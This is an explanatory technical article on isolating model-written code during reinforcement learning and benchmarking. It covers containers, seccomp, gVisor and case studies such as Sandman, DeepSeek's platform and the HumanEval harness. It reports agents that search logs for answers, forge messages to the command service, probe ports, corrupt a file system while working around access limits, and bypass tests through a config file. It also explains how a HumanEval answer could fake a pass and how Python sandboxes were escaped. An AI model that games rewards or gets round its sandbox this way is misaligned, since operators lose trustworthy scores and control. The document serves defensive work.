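# Isolating model-generated code in training and evaluation: containers, system-call filters, gVisor, microVMs, network cut-off and disposable environments

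## What can go wrong when a machine runs code that a model has just written?

Isolating model-generated code means running a program written by a language model inside a sandbox, a bounded environment meant to keep the program's mistakes from affecting anything outside it. This matters most in training and evaluation. During reinforcement learning on code, a model attempts programming tasks many thousands of times, software scores each attempt, and a training algorithm shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. A coding benchmark uses the same sort of task, but only to measure the model. In both cases, a machine runs the programs moments after the model writes them, and there are too many for anyone to read first.

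### Processes, kernels, containers and virtual machines

A process is a running program together with the memory it occupies. A computer runs many processes at once, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, divides the machine among them. The kernel controls memory, files, devices and the network, and determines which process gets the processor next. An ordinary process cannot write to the disk directly. It has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Programs also use system calls to open files, start other processes and send data over the network. Almost every effect a program can have outside its own memory goes through system calls, so several isolation techniques act on these calls.

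A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a private view of files, processes and the network. From the inside, it looks like a small separate computer. The US standards agency, NIST (2017), describes containers as operating-system virtualization "combined with application software packaging", and they are useful here partly because of that packaging. A container starts from an image, which is a bundled copy of a complete file system. For a coding task, the image holds the code to work on, the tools and every library the code depends on, so a thousand attempts can start from the same state.

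All containers on a machine send their system calls to one shared kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, because software imitates a whole computer and a separate operating system boots inside it. If a program crashes that inner kernel, the virtual machine goes down, but the host (the physical machine, with its operating system and the other jobs on it) normally keeps running. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which offers both containers and virtual machines. Its containers start faster and take less memory because they don't run kernels of their own, while its virtual machines handle security-sensitive work for which a shared kernel is a poor fit.

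### Why the code has to run

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) mention two ways to score a program without running it: a linting tool can look for suspicious patterns in the text, or a second language model can act as judge. Neither method establishes that the program works, whereas a test does, at least for the cases it covers, and gives the same kind of answer for every attempt. Training systems therefore collect signals that only execution can supply. Huang and colleagues list exit codes (the number a program returns when it ends, zero for success), printed output and the share of tests passed.

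Model-written code also runs long before scoring. A coding agent, a model that issues commands over many turns, looks through the repository, runs a test, reads the error, edits a file and tries again. It may also install packages or start a database. Each command depends on the results of earlier ones, so the sandbox has to keep running and preserve its state for the whole attempt.

Research groups are sometimes much less careful than this suggests. Rabin and colleagues report anecdotally that individual researchers run generated code directly on a personal laptop with few or no protections.

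### One attempt, from task to reward

A rollout is one attempt by the model at one task, including all its commands and their results. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how a rollout proceeds. Sandman is the service that creates and deletes sandboxes for reinforcement learning at Amazon. It runs each sandbox as a container on a shared cluster, using Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The tasks in the runs they studied come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or change request), the project's code at a fixed earlier version, a task image and a set of tests.

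A worker program receives the task and requests a sandbox. Sandman starts a container from the task image, usually with two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, and makes it available to the worker once a small helper program inside responds to a health check. The helper accepts commands from outside the container and keeps one shell open throughout, so directory changes and background servers persist between commands.

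Then the model and the sandbox take turns. The model, which runs on graphics processors elsewhere, outside the sandbox, produces a command. The worker sends the command in, and the output comes back as text for the model's next turn. A sandbox spends most of its time waiting. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, the model was generating its next action for 74 to 91% of the time. Evaluation software can work the same way. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a framework that stays outside the sandbox and passes in only the commands that the model requests.

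When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, a record of the lines that differ from the original code, leaving out test-configuration files. The trainer then opens a grading sandbox, a separate container from the same task image, restores the official tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. Only the patch is transferred, so installed packages, stray files and processes from the rollout do not reach the grading sandbox. If the tests fail or the patch does not apply, the score is zero.

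The trainer now releases both sandboxes and sends the reward to the learner, the part of the system that updates the model. (In the large October runs, an older trainer released the rollout sandbox before grading began.) *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes another training system for coding agents, which instead uses one fresh sandbox per trial, both for the agent's work and for verifying the final state. This needs one fewer container, but whatever the agent did to its surroundings is still there when the tests run, so the design has to rely on further defences, such as network restrictions that the agent cannot modify.

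Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. Up to 27 runs were active at once on 432 graphics processors. Grading used more sandboxes than the rollouts did, roughly 1.89 million against 1.24 million, because the trainer could use two grading sandboxes for one attempt. Huang and colleagues report a higher rate for DeepSeek's platform, about 3 million sandboxes a day from a single production unit of nearly 160 machines.

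At these volumes, rare faults happen regularly. A fault that affects one sandbox in 100,000 would have occurred about thirty times in Amazon's fortnight, and would occur about thirty times a day at DeepSeek. Faulty programs are also common. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex model, cited the fact that generated programs are "often incorrect" as a reason to treat running them as a security risk.

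The sandbox in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* was meant to keep model-generated programs from altering the host or exfiltrating its data.

Amazon's reinforcement learning runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, eight in this case, and moves the model towards the better ones. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. A task is therefore useful only if some attempts fail, so the sandboxes have to cope with failed attempts as well as successful ones.

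### Accidental harm

Accidental harm here means damage that the operator did not intend and nobody instructed the model to cause. It can come from a bug, such as a loop that never ends or a clean-up script that deletes the wrong directory. It can also come from a model pursuing its goal by a route the operator never meant to leave open. Huang and colleagues saw agents search the platform's log files for leftover answers and forge messages to the service that runs their commands. The definition depends on what the operator wanted and asked for, so it does not require a view on whether a model has intentions.

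This difference matters when choosing a boundary, because a buggy program usually fails when it is refused permission, while an overreaching agent gets the error message back as text and may try something else on its next turn. After DeepSeek's engineers had restricted access to certain files, one agent looking for an answer tried to get at protected contents by swapping the stored data of two files. As a side effect, the attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

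UK AISI made a similar distinction in August 2025. It named agents "accidentally damaging infrastructure" as its primary current concern, separate from evaluations that deliberately test whether an agent can escape and from misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes unprompted. Overreach can closely resemble that last category, and an operator cannot always tell the two apart from a log of commands. Deliberate tests can also cause accidents. In one of DeepSeek's security exercises, an agent ran attack commands in its own container instead of on the target machine and crashed the kernel the container was running on.

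A boundary that is good enough against accidents may still fail against a determined attacker. Yan and colleagues say they do not claim to protect against a malicious neighbour on the same cluster.

### Six classes of harm

The test suite by Rabin and colleagues comes closest to a ready-made list of what can go wrong. Its 51 checks run inside a test environment, and each imitates something malicious code might do. Nineteen test for exposed information, seventeen for file manipulation, eight for outside communication, and seven for "dangerous operations" such as filling the disk or shutting the system down. The suite was designed with hostile code in mind, but its categories also cover accidents fairly well, since a typing error can delete a directory too. It has no category for state that one run leaves behind for the next, or for false scores, but both problems have occurred in training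 systems.

| Class of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Damage to host files or other jobs | A text search through every directory read a special system file and crashed the kernel (Huang and colleagues). |
| Exhaustion of processor, memory or disk | A command that prints without end filled tens of gigabytes of storage with its recorded output (Huang and colleagues). |
| Reading secrets or credentials | Sandboxes without network rules could get access tokens for the cloud's metadata service, from which a machine can fetch its credentials (Yan and colleagues). |
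| Contact with outside systems | Agents in search of existing solutions scanned ports and services for reachable software mirrors (Huang and colleagues). |
| Leftover state that alters later runs | In a test with planted debris, grading sandboxes gave wrong verdicts after a plain reset of the code repository (Yan and colleagues). |
| A false score or reward | An agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests (Yan and colleagues). |

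One event can belong to several classes. Endless output uses up storage, then harms other jobs once it fills the disk they share. Code that searches for outside solutions may pass a test, but that pass is weak evidence of the model's ability.

Unlike the other problems, leftover state and false scores can leave the machine unharmed. People quickly notice a crashed kernel, but a wrong reward looks like any other number. It misstates the model's ability on a benchmark and does more harm in training, which reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), who work at the sandbox vendor Daytona, say in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that isolation should prevent one attempt from contaminating another or distorting the reward.

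Some false results involve no misconduct by the model. An earlier version of Sandman's helper program could report a failed command as a success if the message with the exit code arrived in pieces, and the records do not show how often this happened. Before training, Yan and colleagues graded an empty patch as a check and found that it passed the official tests for two SWE-bench Verified tasks, a fault that no sandbox would have caught.

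## How did the Codex team isolate generated programs, and what did later benchmarks do?

Codex was a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on Python code from GitHub. To evaluate it, the team wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the name and description of one Python function, and the model writes the body. An average of 7.7 unit tests per problem then call the function with known inputs and check its outputs. The team sampled 200 solutions to each problem, so one full evaluation meant running 32,800 programs.

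### The Codex sandbox

The Codex team explained its precautions in three paragraphs of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It worried about faulty generated programs and about programs from public repositories, whose intent was unknown. Earlier research had found malicious programs on GitHub that altered the environment they ran in. The sandbox had to stop programs from changing the host or network, gaining persistence there (leaving something behind that outlives the program), reaching sensitive resources, or copying data out. The team didn't list preventing memory or disk exhaustion, or false scores, among these goals.

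OpenAI's training infrastructure ran on Kubernetes, so the Codex team ran generated programs in containers. The team chose gVisor over Docker, the best-known container software, because Docker can share the host's resources with a container, and a malicious container might use them to compromise the host. gVisor handles a container's system calls itself, in place of the host's kernel.

gVisor protected the host, but a program inside it could still have sent requests to other machines. For those the team wrote firewall rules with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, here to filter network traffic. The rules blocked connections in both directions, except the ones needed to control the experiment.

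The three paragraphs give no figures for how much the sandbox slowed the tests and describe no attempts to break out of it. They are good evidence of what OpenAI thought necessary in 2021, but not of how well the sandbox worked.

### The public HumanEval harness

Most people who ran HumanEval did so without that sandbox. They used OpenAI's public harness, *human-eval* (the program that runs the benchmark and computes the score), which leaves sandboxing to the user. OpenAI disabled the line that executes generated code by turning it into a comment, so that users would have to read a warning before enabling it. In the warning, OpenAI urges users to run the harness only inside "a robust security sandbox". Next to the disabled line, the developers add that they think overt malice is highly unlikely in this test, but that generated code may act destructively because the model lacks capability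 or alignment.

Once a user has enabled the line, the harness starts a new Python process for each answer and moves it into a temporary directory. The new process calls the function `reliability_guard`, joins the problem, the answer and the tests into one program, and runs it with its output discarded. An alarm inside the process goes off after the time limit, commonly three seconds. The main process waits one second longer and kills the new process if it is still running. The harness records each answer as passed, failed or timed out. In OpenAI's example run, all 32,800 programs took a little over 16 minutes, or about 34 per second.

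The guard replaces about thirty Python functions with `None`, Python's empty value, so that calling them produces an error. These include functions that delete and rename files, change permissions, and start or kill processes. This is meant to stop accidents such as a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine can't start another process. The guard can also cap memory, but the harness doesn't set a limit. OpenAI warns that correct programs may fail when the machine runs short of memory, so one program that uses too much could in principle make a correct one fail.

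Other benchmarks reused this code, including its disclaimer. The guard in *effibench-leaderboard / execution.py*, part of a benchmark for the efficiency of generated code, keeps the original note: "This function is NOT a security sandbox."

### Why switching off Python functions is not isolation

Setting `os.remove` to `None`, as the guard does, only changes what one name in one Python module refers to. The kernel still gives the process all the permissions of the user who started it, so the process can delete files in many other ways. On Linux, for instance, the `os` module takes its `remove` function from a lower-level module called `posix`, and the guard leaves the copy there untouched.

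A generated program can do damage by accident without bypassing the guard, because the guard doesn't disable `open`. If the program opens a file for writing under a relative name, the file is created in the temporary directory and does no harm. If it uses the full path of an existing file, such as the user's notes, Python empties that file. The program can also read any password file that the user can read, and Python's network functions still work.

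Python's developers had learned this lesson long before Codex. Python once shipped with modules for running untrusted code in a "padded cell" inside the interpreter. According to Python's *Restricted Execution* page, the developers disabled these modules in version 2.3 because of security holes they could not easily fix. Victor Stinner, a Python developer, then spent three years on a similar project. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), he explained why he was giving it up.

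Stinner's sandbox hid dangerous functions from untrusted code, but people kept finding ways to reach them. Three months after the first release, someone escaped by modifying the dictionary in which Python keeps its built-in functions. Stinner blocked the operations involved, but someone else then modified the dictionary by another method. During a security challenge in 2013, testers found two more holes in less than a day. The first let untrusted code read a line of any file by trying to compile the file as code and reading the resulting error message. The second let it start from an error object and follow the chain of active function calls back to the trusted part of the program.

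Each fix also removed features that legitimate programs use, and eventually untrusted code could no longer delete a dictionary entry. Stinner concluded that the security of such a sandbox depends on all of Python's core, more than 126,000 lines of C, and that the entire Python process has to run inside an external sandbox.

His testers were trying to escape, which answers to HumanEval problems aren't normally written to do. But an answer could also use the chain of function calls to fake its score. It runs in the same process as the tests, and the harness function that records the verdict is one step back in the chain. By going back that step, the answer could write "passed" into the list of results before the tests ran, and the harness reads only the first entry. The guard doesn't prevent this. It was a remote possibility with the models of 2021, but it is a more serious one in reinforcement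 learning, where a pass earns a reward however the program got it.

The separate process is the sound part of HumanEval's design. HumanEval's inner alarm does not stop long calculations in functions written in C, the same weakness that led Stinner to remove the time limit from his sandbox. The outer limit still stops such programs, because the main process has the kernel kill the separate process and the program can't block that.

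Some later sandboxes extended this approach, still restricting a single process but having the kernel enforce more of the limits. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a project that generates test cases for reinforcement learning on code, runs programs in a sandbox called Judge. Before a program starts, Judge switches from administrator rights to an ordinary user account, then confines the program to a restricted part of the file system. It also monitors system calls, memory and running time from outside. Because these restrictions don't depend on Python, a program can't undo them by finding a Python function left enabled by mistake.

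### SWE-bench moves to containers

SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was selected, is harder to set up than HumanEval, whose answers need little more than Python to run. Each SWE-bench patch is for a large project and has to run against that project's own tests, with the right versions of Python and every library. Those versions differ from task to task.

SWE-bench first used conda, a tool that installs separate sets of packages on one machine. Its maintainers had assumed that conda would give everyone the same results, but they explain in *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) that it left too much unspecified. In April 2024 they began to fix package versions explicitly, but results still varied with the platform and the user's configuration. On 27 June 2024 they released a new harness with a separate Docker image for every task. They had developed it with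 OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities.

The Codex team had rejected plain Docker as too weak a boundary. Three years later, SWE-bench adopted it to get the same score on every machine, and all the reasons in its announcement concern reproducibility. Docker also isolated the tests, which was a clear improvement for users who had been running them directly on a workstation.

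The maintainers checked the new harness by running it with the known correct solutions. It consistently marked all 300 tasks in the smaller SWE-bench Lite as solved, and 2,289 of the 2,294 in the full benchmark. A model could give the right answer on any of the other five and still fail.

SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers of images. A base image holds general tools, about 60 environment images hold packages shared by groups of tasks, and an instance image adds what one task needs. The harness grades each patch in a container started from the instance image.

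Storage became the main problem. By default, the harness keeps the two shared layers, about 100 GB, and rebuilds the rest. Keeping every image took about 2,000 GB at release, but cut the time for SWE-bench Lite on a 16-core machine from about 30 minutes to 15 or less. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later rearranged the layers so that tasks shared more of them, which fitted 2,290 images into 67 GiB. It could then run all of SWE-bench Verified in 62 minutes on one 32-core machine.

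### Execution as a service

Reproducible images solved the problem for one benchmark in one language. Groups that trained and tested models on many languages had to maintain a compiler, libraries and a test runner for each language, and several set up shared services to run the code.

SandboxFusion, which ByteDance's Seed team released with *FullStack Bench* (2024), is one of these services. The benchmark has 3,374 problems in 16 languages, and SandboxFusion runs them and other coding datasets through a single interface. ms-enclave, a sandbox library that can use SandboxFusion in place of a local Docker installation, describes it as stateless, meaning that each request is independent of earlier ones. The caller sends code over the network and gets the result back.

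MPLSandbox, a service described in *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), takes a similar approach, with a separate container for each of eight languages. It detects the language if the caller doesn't name it. Each container has limits on memory, running time and the number of processes. The process limit protects against fork bombs more reliably than HumanEval's guard because the kernel enforces it whatever language or function the program uses to copy itself.

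The service also has a separate driver machine that monitors the sandbox machines and restarts any that crash, so a bad program need not interrupt a training run. Dou and colleagues used 16 training machines and two sandbox machines in their experiments. They recommend keeping training and sandbox machines separate so that generated programs don't compete with training for memory and processor time.

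By 2025, benchmarks commonly used containers even to run single functions. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used them to run code in over 30 languages. *EffiBench-X* (2025), which measures how fast generated code runs, started a dedicated container for every execution. It also tied each worker's container to its own physical processor cores, because load from other workers could otherwise make a solution look slow.

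### From one function to hours of shell commands

A stateless service suits a finished program, but an agent needs its earlier work to persist between steps. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line agents, requires this persistence. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories, including security, data science and scientific computing. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used the benchmark to test an automated research system, with the agent typing keystrokes into a terminal session that stayed open throughout the task.

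These tasks run in a framework called Harbor. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) uses Harbor's format for longer problems. Each task consists of a written instruction, a Docker image with the data and tools, a configuration file, and a reference solution or simulator for grading. One task is to repair the software a robot uses to map its surroundings. A single subtask can take from many minutes to hours, and an agent may issue hundreds of commands before it finishes or runs out of time.

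*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) allowed five hours for each attempt at a Terminal-Bench 2.1 task. That is more than eighteen times as long as OpenAI's example run took for all 32,800 HumanEval programs.

HumanEval's guard would not work here even if it were secure, because it disables most of the functions an agent needs to repair a project. The agent has to delete files, start processes, change permissions and install packages. The limits therefore have to be set outside the environment, so that the agent can do almost anything inside it. With that freedom, much more can go wrong inside the environment. For example, a server started in the first hour may still be running in the fourth, and a package upgrade may break something that worked before.

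Such debris can affect the score. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a task counts as passed if the container's own verifier gives full marks, according to *HARBOR* (2026), a paper on tuning agent software (not on the framework of the same name). Amazon's training system, by contrast, moves only the patch into a fresh grading sandbox. Many command-line tasks don't allow that, because their result is a working server or a changed system configuration, which a patch can't carry over.

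Putting whole environments into containers also causes failures unrelated to the model. *TerminalWorld* (2026), another command-line benchmark, used Harbor to start a fresh container for each task. A few images were too heavy to start within the time limit, so no agent could begin those tasks. Most agents also had to run inside the container, so Harbor first had to download and set up the software each one needed.

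### What evaluation frameworks offer in 2026

An ordinary Docker container is now the usual starting point. Harbor's Docker backend, the SWE-bench harness and AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, all use one. AISI's *Sandboxes* lists two built-in types, `docker` and `local`. The `local` type runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and AISI advises using it only when the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox. OpenAI attached the same condition to the HumanEval harness.

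Choosing `docker` isolates only the work that tools pass into the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that tool calls themselves run in the main evaluation process. The built-in shell tool passes its commands into the sandbox, but a tool that an evaluator writes without this step runs with the evaluator's own permissions, however strong the sandbox is.

Inspect has extensions that isolate code more strongly or run it remotely. AISI notes that it can also run untrusted code through Kubernetes, Modal, Proxmox and Vagrant. Proxmox and Vagrant can supply full virtual machines. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* adds the cloud service Daytona for people who don't want to run Docker on their own machine. An evaluator who shares the Codex team's doubts about plain containers has to choose one of these options deliberately.

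## What do containers and system-call filters stop, and what do they leave shared?

A runtime, the software that starts a sandbox and enforces its boundary, builds a Linux container by combining several kernel features. Docker and Kubernetes usually use a runtime called runc. Operators can switch most of the kernel features on or off separately, so two systems that both run code in containers can protect their hosts quite differently.

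### Namespaces

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that all processes on the machine would otherwise share.

The mount namespace does this for files. It is a private list of file systems and the paths at which they appear. The runtime mounts the task image at `/`, so `/etc/passwd` is the image's file, and the host's file has no path inside the container. The image itself stays unchanged, because Docker keeps a container's changes in a separate layer on top of it. Deleting a file adds a mark to that layer that hides the original, and the next container from the same image has the file again. The mount namespace prevents most damage to host files and most reading of host secrets, but it can't protect a host directory that the operator has mounted in the container.

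The process namespace gives a sandbox its own process numbers, and programs inside can't see or signal processes outside. If a script in a container runs `pkill python` to restart its own server, it kills only the sandbox's Python processes, whereas the same command run directly on a workstation could also kill the evaluation harness. When the first process in the namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others, so background servers don't survive the container.

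Each network namespace has its own addresses and ports, so two attempts at the same task can both start a server on port 8000 without conflict if they run in separate namespaces. But the runtime normally connects each namespace to the outside network, so blocking contact with outside systems requires additional traffic rules.

The user namespace translates user identities, so a program can be root (the administrator account) inside the sandbox while the kernel treats it as an ordinary user outside. If another layer fails, this limits damage to host files and exposure of secrets. Docker and Kubernetes don't create a user namespace by default. Without one, root in the container is the same user as root on the host, and only the other layers restrict it.

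### Control groups, capabilities and read-only mounts

Control groups are the main defence against programs that exhaust processor time or memory, which namespaces don't limit. A sandbox with two virtual processors can use 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100-millisecond period, and the kernel then pauses it until the next period. If a group reaches its memory limit and the kernel can't free any, the kernel kills a process in that group. Control groups also limit the number of processes, which stops fork bombs.

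Docker sets none of these limits unless the user asks for them. Amazon's Sandman reserves all the processor time and memory that each sandbox is allowed to use, so its sandboxes can't use up memory that the cluster has reserved for others.

A memory limit protects the host, but the sandbox may still lose its work. Yan and colleagues tested an older version of Sandman's helper program with a command that printed endlessly. The output reached the sandbox's 2 GiB memory limit in under ten seconds, and the kernel killed the helper. The current version keeps output up to a cap and discards the rest. In the same test, it read more than 5 GiB, and the command ended at its normal 20-second time limit.

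Control groups can slow disk reads and writes, but they don't limit disk space, so they would not have prevented DeepSeek's accident with endless recorded output. Limiting disk space requires a separate quota.

Capabilities divide root's power into about forty separate permissions, such as setting the clock, rebooting the machine and mounting file systems. Docker normally gives a container's root user 14 of them and withholds the rest, including these three. This blocks several ways of damaging the host or disturbing its other jobs. For example, containers share the host's date and time, so without this restriction a test that sets the date to 2030 would change it for everything on the machine. A "privileged" container gets all the capabilities, so it is a poor place to run generated code.

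Sandman uses capabilities to protect its network rules. Short-lived set-up containers have the capability to configure the network, which they use to install the rules. The container that runs the generated code doesn't have that capability, so an agent can't remove the rules, even as root.

A read-only mount lets programs read a directory but not write to it. Sandman mounts its helper program into the sandbox this way. Read-only mounts also suit datasets and package caches that many sandboxes share, because one attempt can't corrupt them for the next. However, programs in the sandbox can still read any access key stored in a read-only directory. Some operators make the container's whole root file system read-only, but a coding agent that has to install packages can't do much there.

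Namespaces, control groups and the container's file system take time mainly at the start, when they are set up, and barely slow down a program once it is running. *Enabling rootless Linux Containers in multi-user environments* (2017) timed a particle-physics program in several environments and found that its speed in Docker was very close to its speed on the bare machine.

### Seccomp filters

The shared kernel is still exposed. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes system calls as the primary interface through which a process in a container can exploit the kernel's bugs. Seccomp, short for "secure computing", limits which system calls a process can make.

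On common 64-bit processors, a program makes a system call by putting the call's number in one register and up to six arguments in others, then executing a special instruction. Before the kernel handles the request, it runs the seccomp filter, a small program that checks the number, and sometimes the arguments, against a list. Depending on the result, the kernel allows the call, returns an error, logs it, sends the thread a signal, or kills the thread or the whole process. *Draco* (Skarlatos, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a filter that allows call number 135 with either of two argument values and otherwise kills the process.

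A filter keeps no record of earlier calls. It can't allow a program ten deletions and refuse the eleventh.

The filter also can't read data behind a pointer. To open a file, a program stores the file's name in memory and passes a pointer, the address where the name begins. The filter receives only that address, not the name. The kernel's developers made this restriction on purpose, because if a filter could read the name, another thread in the program could replace it after the check and before the kernel opened the file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes how the restriction prevents such attacks. It also states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build one.

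Docker's default system-call filter allows a list of calls and refuses all others with a permission error. By Docker's count, it blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. Many of these, such as the calls for rebooting, loading kernel modules, mounting file systems and setting the clock, also require a capability that the container lacks, so the filter is a second safeguard against them.

The filter adds protection of its own by blocking some calls that need no special capability. It blocks access to the kernel keyring, a store for passwords and cryptographic keys that containers share. It also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for input and output, because attackers had found ways to break out of containers through its bugs.

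In 2026, Docker added a filter rule against a flaw in the kernel's cryptography interface that let a process in a container gain extra privileges. Programs reach this interface through `socket`, the call that also opens ordinary network connections. The socket type is passed as a plain number, so the filter can refuse only this type. Some older processor architectures also have `socketcall`, which passes the same information through a pointer. The filter can't read the type through the pointer, so Docker blocks the whole call.

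The default filter still allows almost everything that ordinary programs do, including deleting files, starting processes, allocating memory and sending data, which are the calls behind most accidents. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017) found that popular Docker containers used less than 34% of the calls the default filter allowed, so an operator could write a much stricter filter for a known program. The 2026 survey describes a large body of research on generating such filters automatically. A stricter filter could work for a service that only runs short Python functions, but a coding agent may start a compiler, a database or a debugger, and nobody knows in advance which calls it will need.

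### What a filter costs

The filter runs on every system call, so its overhead depends on how often a program makes system calls. Skarlatos and colleagues measured this overhead in Docker containers on Linux 5.3, using containers without a filter as the baseline.

| Filter | Extra time, applications such as web servers and databases | Extra time, small benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's default | 5% | 12% |
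| Only the calls the program uses | 4% | 9% |
| The same calls, with exact arguments | 14% | 25% |
| The same calls and arguments, checked twice | 21% | 42% |

Checking a system call's arguments takes much longer than checking its number, which helps explain why Docker's profile checked only seven distinct argument values at the time. The kernel compiled the filters to fast native code in these tests. Many Linux distributions disabled that compiler by default, so their users would have seen larger slowdowns.

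A kernel patch proposed in *seccomp* (Zhu, 2020) reduced filtering overhead by caching which system calls a filter allows regardless of their arguments. The patch cut the overhead of one simple filter from about 40 to 23 nanoseconds per call. It also cut the overhead of Docker's filter from 60% to 30% on a benchmark that does little except make system calls. *AIRIC* (2023) tested a realistic workload by running software for mobile-phone base stations in containers. Docker's filter added about 1.4% of processor time per base station, or about 7% in total with five.

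This slowdown should affect coding agents even less, because their sandboxes mostly sit waiting for the model. In the Amazon traces, at most 26% of the total time was left for running commands, so a 5% slowdown in those commands would add at most about 1.3% to the total.

### Kubernetes leaves the filter off

Docker applies its default system-call filter to containers automatically, but someone who moves an image from Docker to a Kubernetes cluster may lose the filter without noticing. Kubernetes has three settings: `RuntimeDefault` applies the runtime's own profile, `Localhost` loads a custom one from the machine's disk, and `Unconfined` applies none. Privileged containers always run unconfined.

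When seccomp support became stable, the Kubernetes (2021) developers noted that `Unconfined` was still the default, for compatibility with older versions. They acknowledged that this made workloads more likely to run with no filter and wanted it fixed in the long term. The proposal that followed, Kubernetes' *KEP-2413*, changes the default to `RuntimeDefault`, but only on machines where an administrator enables an option. The developers' suggested release note for the stable version still left that step to administrators and warned that performance might suffer.

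### One bad script, layer by layer

Suppose a model writes a script to tidy up a data-processing project. The script has three faults. It deletes the whole project directory instead of a temporary folder, it adds data to a list without stopping, and it opens `/data/results.csv` for writing, which empties the file. The operator has mistakenly mounted a host folder at `/data` and left it writable. The script runs as root in a Docker container with an 8 GiB memory limit and Docker's default capabilities and system-call filter.

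The deletion succeeds because seccomp allows it and root has permission. But the mount namespace confines it to the sandbox's own copy of the project, so the host's files are unaffected. The model's attempt at the task has probably failed, but the next container from the same image starts with the project intact.

When the growing list reaches the 8 GiB limit, the kernel kills the script, and other jobs continue normally. Without the limit, the script could have kept using memory until the whole machine ran short, and the kernel might then have killed another job's process to free some.

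None of these layers protects `results.csv` from deletion. The operator put its path in the sandbox's mount namespace, so the script can reach it. Control groups don't restrict which files a program opens, and Docker's default capabilities let root ignore ordinary file permissions. The seccomp filter receives a permitted call and a memory address, as it would if the script were deleting a harmless file. If the script had started its deletion at `/` instead of the project directory, it would have emptied the rest of the host folder too.

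A read-only mount would have protected the file. A user namespace would probably have protected it too, if the host's root user owned it, because the kernel would have treated the script as an ordinary user without permission to write. If the folder also held an access key that any user could read, the only way to keep the key secret would have been not to mount the folder.

The DeepSeek accident in which a text search crashed the kernel is similar. The search opened and read files, which every useful program has to do. A filter can't allow those system calls for source code but refuse them for one dangerous system file. Either the runtime has to hide that file, or the sandbox needs its own kernel.

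### Sandman's published boundaries

Sandman is a useful real case because Yan and colleagues publish both what its boundaries protect and what they don't.

| Boundary | Protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | runc containers without privileged mode; sandboxes with network rules can't open raw sockets, which let a program build its own network packets | Shared kernel; code runs as root; no seccomp profile, user namespace or read-only root file system |
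| Outgoing traffic | Rules inside each guarded sandbox block everything except internal traffic and replies | Sandboxes without those rules |
| Incoming commands | A separate secret token for each sandbox, plus a list of permitted senders | Misuse in the past, because there are no request logs |
| Cloud metadata service | The rules on outgoing traffic | Sandboxes without those rules |

The missing filter in the first row is a smaller weakness than it looks for a system that runs millions of generated programs as root, since an unprivileged container already lacks the capabilities to reboot the machine, mount disks or load kernel modules. Amazon mainly gives up protection around interfaces that need no capability, such as io_uring. An agent that keeps trying other routes after each refusal is more of a concern here than a buggy clean-up script, which is unlikely to escape through one of these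 interfaces by accident.

Even an ordinary bug can crash the shared kernel. One machine type that Amazon uses has enough memory for 21 sandboxes of the usual size, and a kernel crash would end all of them, along with any other jobs on the machine. The learner runs elsewhere, so the crash would not directly stop it.

Yan and colleagues kept runc partly because microVMs would have required bare-metal machines or nested virtualization. That doesn't explain the missing filter or the use of root, since an operator can change both while keeping runc. Their tests suggest that these changes might be fairly easy. They compared Sandman with agent-sandbox, an open-source system, which they ran without root and with the default seccomp profile. Agent-sandbox started 1,024 sandboxes from a SWE-bench task image, and every command succeeded, although the commands did nothing, so this was an easy test. In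 a separate experiment, they graded the correct patches for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different conditions, including as root and as an ordinary user. Some verdicts changed with the conditions, and they traced these changes to network access and processor limits, and none to the choice of user. Some patches written by agents did get different results for the two users, so switching away from root would still need testing.

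The row on incoming commands comes from a mistake that a private network namespace didn't prevent. Each sandbox had its own address, but other containers on the cluster could reach it, and Sandman's helper accepted commands without checking who sent them. In a live check, an unrelated container ran commands in sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked. With the same access to a grading sandbox, it could have altered files and changed a reward.

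Amazon has since added the tokens and the list of permitted senders, but the 122 October training runs didn't have them. In 48 of those runs, the sandboxes had no rules on outgoing traffic either. Yan and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had exploited the open helper, but they hadn't audited for it.

### SWE-MiniSandbox: isolation without a container

Some research groups can't use even Sandman's arrangement, because their clusters don't allow containers or because they can't store thousands of images. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only a small part of a container. Each task gets a mount namespace and a private directory. The system copies the project and its Python packages into that directory and makes a few system directories available there. It then uses the Unix command `chroot` to make the private directory look like the top of the file system. The agent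 works in a terminal session inside that directory.

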